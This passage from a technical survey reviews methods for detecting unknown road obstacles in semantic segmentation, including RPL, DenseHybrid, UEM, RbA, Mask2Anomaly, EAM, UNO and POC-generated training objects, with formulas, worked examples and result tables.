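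$$-\log\frac{e^{u\cdot v^+/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot v^+/\tau}+\sum_{v^-}e^{u\cdot v^-/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.1.$$

The loss falls when vectors with the same label become more alike and vectors with opposite labels become less alike. The comparison vectors come from street scenes and from whole COCO images, in which the pixels around the objects count as normal. The module is therefore trained on outliers in settings such as kitchens and meadows as well as streets.

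The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent for different ways of training the module.

| Training of the added module | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy loss | 52.1 / 5.0 | 49.2 / 28.6 |
| Energy margins | 51.5 / 6.6 | 52.7 / 34.4 |
| RPL's energy loss | 56.9 / 4.5 | 57.3 / 32.0 |
| The same with entropy matching | 63.7 / 3.8 | 63.0 / 30.7 |
| Also contrastive loss, street scenes only | 67.4 / 4.3 | 62.6 / 25.8 |
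| Also contrastive loss, street scenes and COCO | 70.6 / 2.5 | 71.6 / 17.7 |

On Road Anomaly, whose web photographs differ most from Cityscapes, the contrastive loss did not improve AP without the COCO surroundings. Adding them raised AP by nine points, so the variety of backgrounds seems to matter more on this dataset than the contrastive loss itself.

The module also depends on the frozen features. When the team classified the module's output directly, without adding it to those features, AP on Fishyscapes LostAndFound fell from 56.9% to 32.6%.

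PEBAL's loss works much better when it is used to train the separate RPL module. On the 30 validation images of RoadObstacle21, AP rose from about 10% with PEBAL itself to 84% with this combination, so the loss alone does not explain PEBAL's poor result. Part of the gain may come from the larger number of trained weights, which is 30.9 million in the RPL module and 1.3 million in the block that PEBAL trains.

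### Outliers that resemble some classes more than others

Fixed energy margins treat all pasted pixels alike, although a network mistakes them for some known classes far more often than for others. Choi pasted COCO objects into 10,000 street scenes and recorded how a trained network classified the pasted pixels. It labelled 15.3% of them as road, 15.3% as person, 12.0% as truck and 10.7% as building, but only 1.3% as sidewalk and 0.2% as sky.

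Balanced energy regularisation puts more pressure on pasted pixels that resemble the common classes. Let $P_j$ be the share of class $j$ in that count and $p_j$ the network's probability of class $j$ for the pixel being trained on. Then

$$Z=\sum_j p_j\,\frac{P_j^{\gamma}}{\sum_k P_k^{\gamma}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=Z\,\max(0,\;m_{\text{out}}+\alpha Z-E)^2,$$

with $\gamma=3$, $\alpha=5$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-6$. The published formula has the difference inside the maximum the other way round, which would punish outliers for having high energy. The form here follows the verbal description.

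A pasted pixel that the network confidently classifies as road has a $Z$ of about 0.29, so its energy has to reach −4.6 instead of −6. A pasted pixel that it classifies as sidewalk has a $Z$ of about 0.0002. If both pixels have an energy of −10, the loss is 8.6 for the road pixel and 0.003 for the sidewalk pixel, so the object that looks like sidewalk has almost no effect on training.

Methods for handling imbalance usually do the opposite and give rare cases more weight. Favouring common cases makes sense if real unknown objects get the same wrong labels as pasted ones. In LostAndFound the obstacles lie on the road, so the mistake that matters is confusing them with road. When Choi reversed the weighting with $\gamma=-3$, FPR95 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound rose from 8.2% to 31.3%, and mIoU fell from 89.1% to 84.3%.

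The main ablation used energy margins and an ordinary classification loss, without PEBAL's abstention class. AP on Fishyscapes LostAndFound was 45.6% with the standard energy loss, 47.1% with only the weight varying, 51.7% with only the margin varying and 54.6% with both. Varying the margin also raises its average, which the experiment does not control for. The higher average probably had little effect, because PEBAL's LostAndFound scores barely changed when its outlier margin moved between −8 and −2.

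Used in PEBAL, the balanced loss raised AP on the hidden Fishyscapes LostAndFound test images from 44.2% to 51.8% and halved FPR95 from 7.6% to 3.8%. On Road Anomaly, it lowered FPR95 from 44.6% to 41.5% but also lowered AP from 45.1% to 43.6%. Weights fitted to pasted COCO objects may work less well for large roadside animals.

The method does not protect segmentation of the known classes. Without the abstention class, mIoU was 88.9% with the balanced loss and 89.1% with the standard one. mIoU was 89.8% at $\gamma=2$, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

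### DenseHybrid: a density and a classifier

RPL and balanced energy regularisation give each pixel a single score from the class logits. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) combines such a score with a separate estimate of the outlier probability, $P(\text{out}\mid x)$. It adds a small output layer for this estimate, as in Bevandić and colleagues' two-head network, and fine-tunes the segmentation network on street scenes with pasted objects from ADE20K.

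The other half of the score is a density, a measure of how common a pixel's appearance is among normal data. It needs no extra output, because one can read the exponentials of the logits as a joint density of input $x$ and class $y$, up to an unknown constant $C$:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{C}.$$

Dividing by the sum over all classes cancels $C$ and gives the ordinary softmax probability, so this reading is compatible with a normal classifier. Adding up over the classes gives the density of the input alone:

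$$p(x)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_k e^{z_k}=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{C}.$$

Free energy is thus the negative logarithm of a density, apart from a constant. The DenseHybrid score is the logarithm of the outlier probability divided by this density:

$$s(x)=\ln\frac{P(\text{out}\mid x)}{p(x)}=\ln P(\text{out}\mid x)+E(x)+\ln C.$$

Nobody can compute $C$ for large images, because that would require a sum over every possible input. But $C$ is the same for all pixels, so leaving it out does not change their ranking.

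The classifier learns a boundary between street scenes and the pasted objects used in training. It can classify an unknown object unlike any of them as normal, because no training example fixed the boundary near it. The density model tends to spread probability too widely around the normal data, so it assigns high probability to some anomalies that lie close to familiar things. Grcić and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with points on a plane, where the combined score avoids most of them.

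Suppose a road pixel has an outlier probability of 0.01 and an energy of −12. Its score is −4.6 − 12 = −16.6. A strange object with the same probability but an energy of −6 scores −10.6. Another object has an energy of −11, close to the road pixel's, but scores −11.1 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9. Both objects score well above the road pixel, although the classifier misses the first and the second has a familiar-looking energy.

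The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\ln p_y-\ln P(\text{in}\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[-\ln P(\text{out}\mid x)-E(x)\big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the influence of the pasted pixels. The last term pushes their energy up, as in RPL but without stopping at zero. Grcić and colleagues also want a high density on normal pixels and leave this to the classification loss, which raises the logit of the correct class relative to the rest. That is only indirect pressure, because the classification loss does not fix the overall level of the logits.

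The table compares the two halves on the Fishyscapes validation sets. It gives AP and FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the last three epochs of training.

| Score | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier classifier only | 42.9 ± 4.2 / 42.1 ± 7.0 | 47.8 ± 5.0 / 41.6 ± 8.3 |
| Density only | 60.5 ± 2.6 / 7.4 ± 0.8 | 54.2 ± 2.1 / 6.2 ± 0.7 |
| Both | 63.8 ± 2.9 / 6.1 ± 0.7 | 60.0 ± 2.0 / 4.9 ± 0.6 |

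The density estimate accounts for most of the performance. Adding the classifier improved all four results, though the gain in AP on LostAndFound is about as large as the variation between epochs. The classifier and the density estimate share features and learn from the same pasted objects, which limits how independent their errors can be.

The extra layer adds 2.8 milliseconds to the 60.9 that a lighter segmentation network needs for a two-megapixel image. On Cityscapes, the fine-tuned DeepLabv3+ network has an mIoU of 81.0%, compared with 80.3% to 81.4% for the networks behind several detectors that leave segmentation unchanged. Grcić and colleagues call the loss of segmentation accuracy negligible.

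### UEM: an outlier model against an inlier model

DenseHybrid divides a probability by a density, and its inventors acknowledge that other formulas might work too. A more principled method compares a pixel's density under an outlier model with its density under an inlier model. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, explain that one density is not enough because a model fitted to one image collection can assign higher values to images from a different one. They also cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the test based on the ratio of the two true densities misses the fewest outliers for a given false alarm rate. This guarantee covers only the true densities, and pasted objects are a rough substitute for everything that might lie on a road.

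Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, build this comparison into UEM. Their backbone is DINOv2, a large network that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. They keep it frozen while they train a decoder and a class head on Cityscapes. They then freeze those too and train UEM on street scenes with pasted COCO objects. UEM takes the DINOv2 features through three small layers and gives each pixel an outlier value $q_{\text{out}}$ and a general inlier value $q_{\text{in}}$. It has 788,000 weights, less than 1% of the 101 million in the segmentation network. The segmentation network's mIoU stays at 82.8%.

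The score also uses the largest class logit of the frozen network:

$$s(x)=\log q_{\text{out}}(x)-\log q_{\text{in}}(x)-\max_k z_k(x).$$

Training applies binary cross-entropy to the score itself, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$ on a pasted pixel and $-\log(1-\sigma(s))$ on a normal one, where $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. UEM thus learns how much to offset the class head's largest logit. If that logit is 12, the difference between the first two terms must exceed 12 for the score to be positive.

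When the class head is an ordinary softmax classifier, the derivation gives the largest log probability, which is the largest logit minus $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Nayal and colleagues drop the second term because it does not affect which class scores highest. But the term varies from pixel to pixel, so dropping it changes the anomaly ranking, probably for the better. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, Shoeb and colleagues tested a DINOv2 network without outlier training and measured an AP of 60.2% for the largest logit and 36.9% for softmax entropy.

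In the main ablation, the class head models each class as a mixture of Gaussians, which gives an inlier density. The table compares this density, UEM's outlier output and the full ratio for two backbones, DINOv2 and Swin, which was trained with labels. AP and FPR95 are in per cent.

| Backbone and score | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, inlier density | 5.5 / 69.2 | 32.3 / 56.5 |
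| Swin, outlier output | 38.3 / 18.1 | 61.5 / 32.3 |
| Swin, ratio | 43.5 / 18.9 | 65.4 / 28.0 |
| DINOv2, inlier density | 15.0 / 40.7 | 64.8 / 28.3 |
| DINOv2, outlier output | 63.5 / 3.8 | 88.5 / 13.6 |
| DINOv2, ratio | 79.0 / 1.6 | 92.9 / 9.0 |

Learning from pasted objects brings the largest gain with either backbone, and the ratio adds another 15 points of AP on LostAndFound with DINOv2. Changing the backbone matters at least as much as changing the score, which complicates comparisons with older detectors. Nayal and colleagues therefore also trained PEBAL on DINOv2. Its AP on Road Anomaly rose from 45.1% to 93.0%, level with UEM, so UEM's whole lead over the original PEBAL there comes from the better features. On the small obstacles of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, PEBAL with DINOv2 reached only 51.1%, compared with 79.0% for UEM.

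UEM still scores each pixel separately, so after thresholding an obstacle can break into fragments, with false alarms scattered around it. The segment-level detector of Shoeb and colleagues avoids this by first dividing the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network. It then compares each segment with 10,000 examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, and classifies the segment as an obstacle if it is more similar to its five nearest obstacle examples than to its five nearest road examples. These examples come from labelled recordings by a test vehicle rather than from pasted objects. The detector produces whole objects without a tuned threshold, but it cannot find an obstacle that the Segment Anything Model fails to separate from the road. On LostAndFound-NoKnown such misses exceed 5%, so the detector never reaches the 95% recall that FPR95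 requires.

### Accuracy once unknown objects count

A frozen network keeps its mIoU on Cityscapes, but that score doesn't include the detector's false alarms. If the detector flags ordinary road as unknown, the car loses the label "road" there even if the class head predicted it correctly. Grcić and colleagues introduced open-set mIoU to account for these errors.

To compute open-set mIoU, they set the detector's threshold so that it catches 95% of anomalous pixels, then replace the predicted class with "unknown" wherever the score exceeds the threshold. They calculate intersection over union for each known class as usual, but false positives also include anomalous pixels assigned to that class, and false negatives also include pixels of the class that the detector flagged. They average over the known classes only. With a perfect detector, open-set mIoU equals ordinary mIoU, so any gap between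 them comes from the detector's mistakes.

Suppose a class has 1,000 pixels, and the network labels 800 of them correctly but also assigns the class to 100 normal pixels that belong to other classes. The ordinary score for the class is 800/1,100, or 73%. If a detector then flags 13% of all these normal pixels as anomalous, 696 correct and 87 wrong ones remain. If it also misses 5 anomalous pixels that receive the class, the open-set score is 696/1,092, or 64%.

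Measuring this requires test images with labels for both the known classes and the anomalies. Grcić and colleagues used the simulated scenes of StreetHazards. They chose the threshold on one test town and applied it to the other, then swapped the two. All figures in the table are percentages. The RPL row comes from Liu and colleagues, who report the two towns separately.

| Detector | FPR95 | mIoU, known classes only | Open-set mIoU |
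|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 27.9 | 65.0 | 35.1 |
| Largest logit | 22.5 | 65.0 | 41.2 |
| Two-head network, outlier probability | 56.2 | 66.6 | 33.9 |
| Two-head network, combined score | 30.9 | 66.6 | 43.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 17.7 | 61.7 | 43.8 |
| DenseHybrid | 13.0 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| RPL | 8.2 | 65.0 | 58.1 and 54.4 |

DenseHybrid falls from 63.0% to 45.8%, a loss of 17 points. In the example, a false alarm rate of 13% lowered the class's score by only nine points, so the false alarms are probably uneven and affect small classes most, each of which counts as much as road in the average. The strict threshold also contributes to the loss, and a threshold that let more obstacles go undetected would preserve more of the known-class accuracy.

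Ordinary mIoU is a poor guide to how these detectors rank on open-set segmentation. The two-head network segments known classes best but has the lowest open-set score in the table when it uses only its outlier probability. DenseHybrid scores two points lower than the largest logit in ordinary mIoU and almost five higher in open-set mIoU. RPL's frozen network avoids that two-point loss, but this can explain only a small part of its open-set lead over DenseHybrid, which is 12 points in one town and 9 in the other. Most of the lead must come from fewer or better-placed false alarms, since the two detectors have nearly the same AP (31.2% for RPL and 30.2% for DenseHybrid).

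## Outlier training for networks that predict whole masks

PEBAL, RPL, DenseHybrid and UEM score every pixel separately. Mask2Former, a segmentation network published in 2022, instead divides the image into regions and classifies each region as a whole. In a comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, four of the five detectors with the highest AP on RoadObstacle21 use this network: RbA, Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO.

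### How masks become pixel scores

Mask2Former usually has 100 queries, which are learned vectors that each produce one candidate region. For query $i$, the network outputs a mask $m_i$ and class probabilities $p_i$. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the region. The probabilities apply to the region as a whole and cover the 19 known classes plus a "nothing" class for queries that match no region. Masks can overlap and can leave parts of the image uncovered.

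During training, an algorithm pairs each class region in the label map with the query whose output fits it best. That query learns to predict the region's outline and class, and the unpaired queries learn to output "nothing".

The score of class $k$ at pixel $x$ adds up the contributions of all the masks:

$$L_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i(x)\,p_i(k).$$

Each pixel gets the known class with the highest score. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores do not have to add up to one over the known classes, so they can all be low at once.

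Suppose a network predicts two masks for an image. The first has class probabilities of 98% road, 1% sidewalk and 1% "nothing". The second has 96% sidewalk, 2% road and 2% "nothing". The table shows three pixels, one of them on a crate that neither mask covers.

| Pixel | Road mask | Sidewalk mask | Road score | Sidewalk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
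| Border of road and sidewalk | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Crate | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The crate pixel still gets the label "road", but with a score of only 0.05. The simplest anomaly score is the negative of the largest class score, which gives −0.97 for the road, −0.50 for the border and −0.05 for the crate. The crate ranks as most anomalous, but the border's score is about halfway between those of the road and the crate and could easily cause a false alarm.

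A network that predicts masks is not necessarily a good anomaly detector. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone reached an AP of only 10.6% with this simple score on the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) reports 58.5% on the same set with a larger backbone, Swin-B, and one decoder layer instead of nine. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues had found that extra decoder layers improve segmentation of the known classes but worsen anomaly detection.

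### RbA

RbA stands for "rejected by all". Nayal and colleagues began by checking how the queries divide up the classes. For each known class, a single query made most of the high-confidence predictions. When they used only that query and removed all the others, accuracy stayed about the same for most classes, though it fell for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. They therefore treat the class scores as 19 separate yes-or-no classifiers, and a pixel is anomalous if all of them give it a low score:

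$$\text{RbA}(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{19}\tanh L_k(x).$$

The tanh function keeps each term below 1. In the example, RbA is −0.77 for the road, −0.91 for the border and −0.07 for the crate. The border's two medium scores add up, so it now ranks as less anomalous than the middle of the road. The same happens in ambiguous parts of the background, where several classes have weak scores.

For outlier training, Nayal and colleagues chose 300 COCO images at random and kept the same 300 throughout. They pasted an object into each street scene with a probability of 0.1. Over 2,000 iterations with 16 images each, about 3,200 of the 32,000 training images contained a pasted object. On the pasted pixels, they added a squared hinge loss to Mask2Former's usual losses:

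$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RbA}}=\sum_{x\in\text{pasted}}\max\big(0,\;\alpha-\text{RbA}(x)\big)^2,\qquad \alpha=5.$$

The table compares scores and training methods on the same Mask2Former network. The detection results are AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Score or training | mIoU | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class score, no outlier training | 82.25 | 58.5 / 22.1 | 77.3 / 16.9 |
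| RbA score, no outlier training | 82.25 | 61.0 / 10.6 | 78.5 / 11.8 |
| PEBAL training | 75.32 | 62.7 / 25.6 | 79.0 / 7.2 |
| DenseHybrid training | 80.27 | 36.9 / 21.1 | 78.6 / 12.3 |
| RbA training | 82.20 | 70.8 / 6.3 | 85.4 / 6.9 |

The first two rows differ only in the scoring formula. Adding up the class scores, instead of taking the largest one, raised AP by only one or two points but halved FPR95 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. This fits the claim that RbA removes false alarms at borders, although these numbers do not show where the false alarms were.

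The comparison with PEBAL is less clear. Mask2Former's class scores cannot be negative, so a pixel's free energy cannot exceed −log 19, or about −2.94. Nayal and colleagues set PEBAL's outlier margin at −2.5, which no pasted pixel can reach. The energy loss therefore never falls to zero on pasted pixels, which may have contributed to the seven-point drop in mIoU.

RbA's target is also unreachable, because $\alpha$ is 5 and the score is never above zero. The maximum in the formula therefore has no effect, and the loss is the squared distance from 5. Its gradient with respect to the score stays large even on pixels that no mask covers. With $\alpha=0$, the gradient would shrink as the class scores approached zero. FPR95 on Road Anomaly was 9.1% with $\alpha=0$ and 7.0% with $\alpha=5$.

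Nayal and colleagues also compared the hinge loss with a mean squared error that has the same target of 5. They report an FPR95 of 6.3% for the hinge loss and 22.1% for the squared error on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. But the two formulas, as published, are identical at this target, so the difference must have another cause, such as the implementation, and is not evidence for the hinge loss.

Which weights were trained had a clearer effect. Nayal and colleagues trained only the layers that produce the final masks and classes, 0.21% of the network. Training the whole network instead raised AP on Fishyscapes LostAndFound to 73.9%, but lowered it on Road Anomaly from 85.4% to 76.0% and reduced mIoU to 80.81%.

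Much of RbA's lead over the original PEBAL probably comes from the Swin-B backbone. With ResNet101, RbA reached an AP of 47.1% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound and 61.9% on Road Anomaly after outlier training. PEBAL, on a pixel-by-pixel network with the same backbone, reached 59.8% and 62.4%. With WideResNet38, RbA was behind PEBAL on Fishyscapes LostAndFound and ahead on Road Anomaly. Nayal and colleagues kept their Swin-B settings for the older backbones, which may have put those backbones at a disadvantage.

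### Mask2Anomaly

Rai and colleagues changed how Mask2Former's queries gather information, how the network trains on outliers, and how it filters the result.

In Mask2Former's decoder, each query attends only to the pixels inside its current mask. This speeds up training, but an unknown object may lie outside every mask and so have no influence on any query. Mask2Anomaly adds a second attention step over the pixels outside the mask and sums the two results. Without outlier training, this raised AP on the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images from 10.6% to 32.4% and mIoU from 77.4% to 80.5%.

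The outlier training uses AnomalyMix with 300 COCO images and runs for 4,000 iterations. If $s(x)=1-\max_k L_k(x)$ is the anomaly score, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{known}}=\tfrac12\,s(x)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pasted}}=\tfrac12\,\max\big(0,\;0.75-s(x)\big)^2.$$

The formula here follows the paper's verbal description because the published formula has the negative class score in place of $s$, which would penalise known pixels for being classified confidently. A pasted pixel with a road score of 0.97 has a loss of 0.26, and the loss reaches zero once no class scores above 0.25. Rai and colleagues call this contrastive learning because it separates the scores of known and pasted pixels, but it does not compare pairs of pixels as RPL's contrastive loss does.

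The filter relies on the distinction between "things" (countable objects such as cars) and "stuff" (shapeless background such as sky or vegetation). Rai and colleagues assume that unknown objects are things and usually lie on the road, so they set the anomaly score to zero wherever the network detects stuff other than road.

The table shows the effect of removing each part, again on the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images.

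| Version | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Mask2Former | 10.6 | 89.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly without contrastive training | 35.1 | 87.1 |
| Mask2Anomaly without attention outside the mask | 57.2 | 31.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly without the filter | 69.0 | 24.1 |
| Full Mask2Anomaly | 69.4 | 9.5 |

Contrastive training on pasted objects raised AP the most, by 34 points. The filter barely changed AP but removed more than half of the false alarms at 95% recall (FPR95). When Rai and colleagues filtered out things instead of stuff, FPR95 rose to 39.1%, which supports their assumption for this set of road obstacles.

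The 87.1% in the second row overstates the effect of contrastive training on FPR95. With the new attention alone, the network had an FPR95 of 26.0%, so adding the filter without contrastive training made it much worse. The filter probably erased obstacles that the network without contrastive training had mistaken for stuff, and no useful threshold can recover a pixel whose score is zero. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024), training Mask2Anomaly on COCO objects raised AP on Fishyscapes LostAndFound from 36.8% to 64.5% but lowered FPR95 only from 13.9% to 13.1%.

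The choice of COCO images had little effect on Mask2Anomaly's AP, which was 69.4% with one random set of 300 images and 69.2% with another. DenseHybrid's AP varied more, at 56.9% and 48.0%. Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 also changed, from 9.5% to 13.5%. Two runs are too few to measure the variation well.

A longer version of the paper, *Mask2Anomaly* (2023), also uses the masks to separate unknown objects from one another. The method splits the area that no known region covers into connected components and searches for a mask that overlaps each one. If that mask's class probabilities are more uncertain among stuff classes than among thing classes, the component counts as an unknown object.

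### EAM

An unknown object is easy to find when no mask covers it, but sometimes a mask does. In *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023) examined the largest mask value of each pixel in the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images. Almost all normal pixels had a high value. Some anomalous pixels had a low value, but many others had a high one, meaning they belonged strongly to some mask. For these pixels, the only remaining sign of an anomaly is that the mask has no clear known class.

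EAM therefore combines the mask values with the class uncertainty of each mask. It takes the highest known-class probability of every mask and adds these up, weighted by how strongly the pixel belongs to each mask:

$$s_{\text{EAM}}(x)=-\sum_i m_i(x)\,\max_k p_i(k).$$

The simple score adds the masks for each class before taking the maximum, whereas EAM takes the maximum first. In the earlier example, EAM gives −0.98 for the road, −0.97 for the border and −0.07 for the crate. The border pixel could belong to either of two masks, but both have a clear known class, so EAM scores it as familiar.

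*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders of calculation on videos of road obstacles and found very little difference. On LostAndFound, AP was 7.3% for EAM and 7.2% for the simple score, with an FPR95 of about 93% for both. On SOS, another German obstacle set, AP was 71.8% for EAM and 71.4% for the simple score, with an FPR95 of about 64% for both. When FPR95 is this high, the main problem is obstacles that the network mistakes entirely for familiar classes, and a better score at borders does not help with those.

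EAM's outlier training needs no new loss. Grcić and colleagues paste objects from ADE20K into street scenes and label their pixels as void, so no ground-truth mask includes them. Mask2Former's standard mask loss penalises any predicted mask that covers these objects. A pixel-by-pixel classifier could not learn from this label because its loss skips void pixels.

### UNO

EAM teaches masks to avoid pasted objects, but it gives the network no way to mark a region as an unknown object. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, add an outlier class for this purpose and keep it separate from "nothing". Each mask then has probabilities for 21 classes, and the anomaly score is

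$$s_{\text{UNO}}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,\Big(p_i(\text{outlier})-\max_k p_i(k)\Big),$$

where $k$ runs over the known classes only. The "nothing" class still affects the score, because any probability it takes leaves less for the known classes.

Suppose a mask covers a crate pixel with a value of 0.9 and has probabilities of 70% for outlier, 20% for "nothing" and 5% for the most likely known class. The pixel's UNO score is 0.9 × (0.70 − 0.05), or about 0.59. Its EAM score is about −0.05, almost the same as that of the crate pixel that no mask covered. UNO can therefore rank a region recognised as an outlier well above a gap between masks.

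As in DenseHybrid, the second term can detect objects that the outlier output misses because they look unlike the pasted ones. Delić and colleagues attribute the difference between the terms to how each depends on the feature vector that the network uses to compute the classes. The outlier probability depends mainly on the vector's direction, whereas a short vector in any direction gives uncertain class probabilities. They found only a weak correlation between the two terms, so combining them can reduce errors.

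UNO's advantage over EAM on real roads appears modest. On RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 93.2% and an FPR95 of 0.16% for UNO, and 92.9% and 0.52% for EAM. Mean F1 was 77.7 for UNO and 75.6 for EAM. Both use the same type of network, but their training differs in more than the added outlier class, so the gain may not come from that class alone.

### Why masks reduce false alarms, and when they hide obstacles

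In a network that classifies each pixel separately, a crack or wet patch alone can raise the anomaly score of a few pixels. In Mask2Former, those pixels usually fall inside the road mask, so they get the same class as their neighbours. On RoadObstacle21, an average of 70.3% of each region flagged by Mask2Anomaly lay on a real obstacle, compared with 50.1% for DenseHybrid. Mask2Anomaly's filter probably accounts for part of this gain.

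The same mechanism can hide a small obstacle. If no query produces a separate region for a distant box and the road mask extends over it, all of the box's pixels get a high road score. Low resolution makes this more likely, as it did for the two-head network. Mask2Former also computes its masks at a quarter of the input resolution. RbA's single decoder layer updates the queries from features at 1/32 of the input resolution, so a box 12 pixels wide covers less than half the width of one feature position. Rai and colleagues show examples of Mask2Anomaly missing tiny obstacles and one of it flagging a pothole.

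Networks can also miss larger objects by assigning them to a mask of a known class. Nayal and colleagues found that RbA sometimes classified tractors and boats as known vehicles, distant animals as pedestrians, and a toy car on the road as a real car. They note that a nearby toy car and a distant real one can look alike in a single image, so telling them apart may require information about depth or scale.

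These mistakes may affect only a few objects, but they greatly increase FPR95. Without outlier training, EAM had an AP of 76.3% on RoadAnomaly21. It flagged 20% of normal pixels when it caught 90% of the anomalous ones, but catching 95% meant flagging 94% of normal pixels. Some anomalous pixels therefore had lower anomaly scores than almost all normal pixels.

Mask-predicting networks such as EAM and RbA can still have a high false-positive rate after outlier training. On the hidden Fishyscapes LostAndFound images, the trained EAM had a higher AP than PEBAL (63.5% compared with 44.2%), but its FPR95 was 39.2%, compared with 7.6% for PEBAL. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, Shoeb and colleagues list nearly the same AP for RbA and DenseHybrid (79.3% and 78.7%), but an FPR95 of 22.6% for RbA and 2.1% for DenseHybrid.

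### Computing cost and accuracy on known classes

Shoeb and colleagues state that RbA, EAM and UNO use the Swin-L backbone, which has about 200 million parameters and which they consider impractical for real-time use in a car. The experiments in the RbA paper, however, use the smaller Swin-B. Mask2Anomaly uses ResNet-50 and needs about 14% more computation than Mask2Former with the same backbone. All four scores depend on how Mask2Former divides its output into masks and classes, so a developer usually cannot add them to an existing pixel-by-pixel network.

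Studies differ on how much RbA's outlier training reduces accuracy on the known classes. Nayal and colleagues report that it lowered mIoU by 0.05 points, but Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points. Training settings may explain part of the difference. In Nayal and colleagues' tests, mIoU fell by 1.4 points when they trained the whole network and by about one point when they pasted objects into 40% of the street scenes instead of 10%.

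Mask2Anomaly's final mIoU of 78.9% is 1.5 points higher than the unmodified Mask2Former's, which Rai and colleagues present as evidence that the method preserves accuracy. However, the new attention step had already raised mIoU to 80.5% before outlier training, so the outlier training lowered it by about 1.6 points.

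## Generated objects in place of pasted ones, and other sensors

An object pasted into a street scene has a sharp outline, and its lighting and camera noise don't match the rest of the photograph. An image generator can instead draw the object directly into the photograph and match it to its surroundings. If a detector trained on pasted objects partly learns to spot signs of pasting, one trained on generated objects should do better on real obstacles.

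### The POC pipeline

De Jorge and colleagues built POC (Placing Objects in Context) from two existing models. The first is Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps while following a text prompt. In its inpainting mode, it redraws only a chosen part of an existing picture. The second is Grounded SAM, which outlines whatever a text prompt names. Inside it, a detector called Grounding DINO draws a box around the object and the Segment Anything Model traces the outline. POC adds an object in four steps:

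1. Grounded SAM outlines the area that fits a location prompt, which is "the road" for everything except birds. The program picks a region of random size and position inside that area.
2. The program crops a square around the region, and Stable Diffusion draws the object there from a short prompt with its name.
3. Grounded SAM looks for the object in the redrawn region, and its outline becomes the anomaly label. If it finds nothing, the program rejects the image.
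4. The program blends the redrawn image $\tilde x$ into the original $x$ with a blurred mask $m$ of the object:

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-m)\,x+m\,\tilde x.$$

The last step, blending, is necessary because Stable Diffusion also makes small unwanted changes around the object, for example to lane markings. Blending restores the original pixels farther from the object but keeps some of the new ones close to it, including shadows and reflections.

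The generator adapts an object's lighting to the scene, most visibly at night. It also partly adjusts the size, so a bird is much smaller than a garbage bin in the same region. To check the first step, de Jorge and colleagues asked people which of two images looked more realistic. People preferred the image with the object placed on the road in 43% of cases and the one with the object placed at random in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest. The difference is modest partly because road fills much of a Cityscapes image, so a random position is often on the road.

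### Pasted and generated objects compared

De Jorge and colleagues trained RPL, Mask2Anomaly and RbA with each method's original code and settings, changing only the outlier images. The first set of images contained pasted COCO objects. The second contained objects of the same COCO classes generated with POC, and the third contained POC-generated objects from 25 classes that might turn up on a street, such as garbage bags, dumped sofas and horses. The POC sets contain three edited copies of each Cityscapes image, but the number of training steps stayed the same. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

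| Detector and training objects | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL, pasted | 58.4 / 3.2 | 78.3 / 18.1 | 94.3 / 0.3 |
| RPL, generated, same classes | 69.2 / 1.6 | 68.0 / 46.8 | 92.3 / 0.9 |
| RPL, generated, street classes | 74.2 / 2.7 | 78.2 / 26.9 | 93.6 / 0.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly, pasted | 64.5 / 13.1 | 94.7 / 3.3 | 94.8 / 0.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly, generated, same classes | 73.0 / 9.2 | 92.1 / 8.4 | 96.0 / 0.1 |
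| Mask2Anomaly, generated, street classes | 68.8 / 11.4 | 93.8 / 2.1 | 95.3 / 0.3 |
| RbA, pasted | 70.9 / 8.7 | 91.1 / 5.4 | 98.2 / 0.04 |
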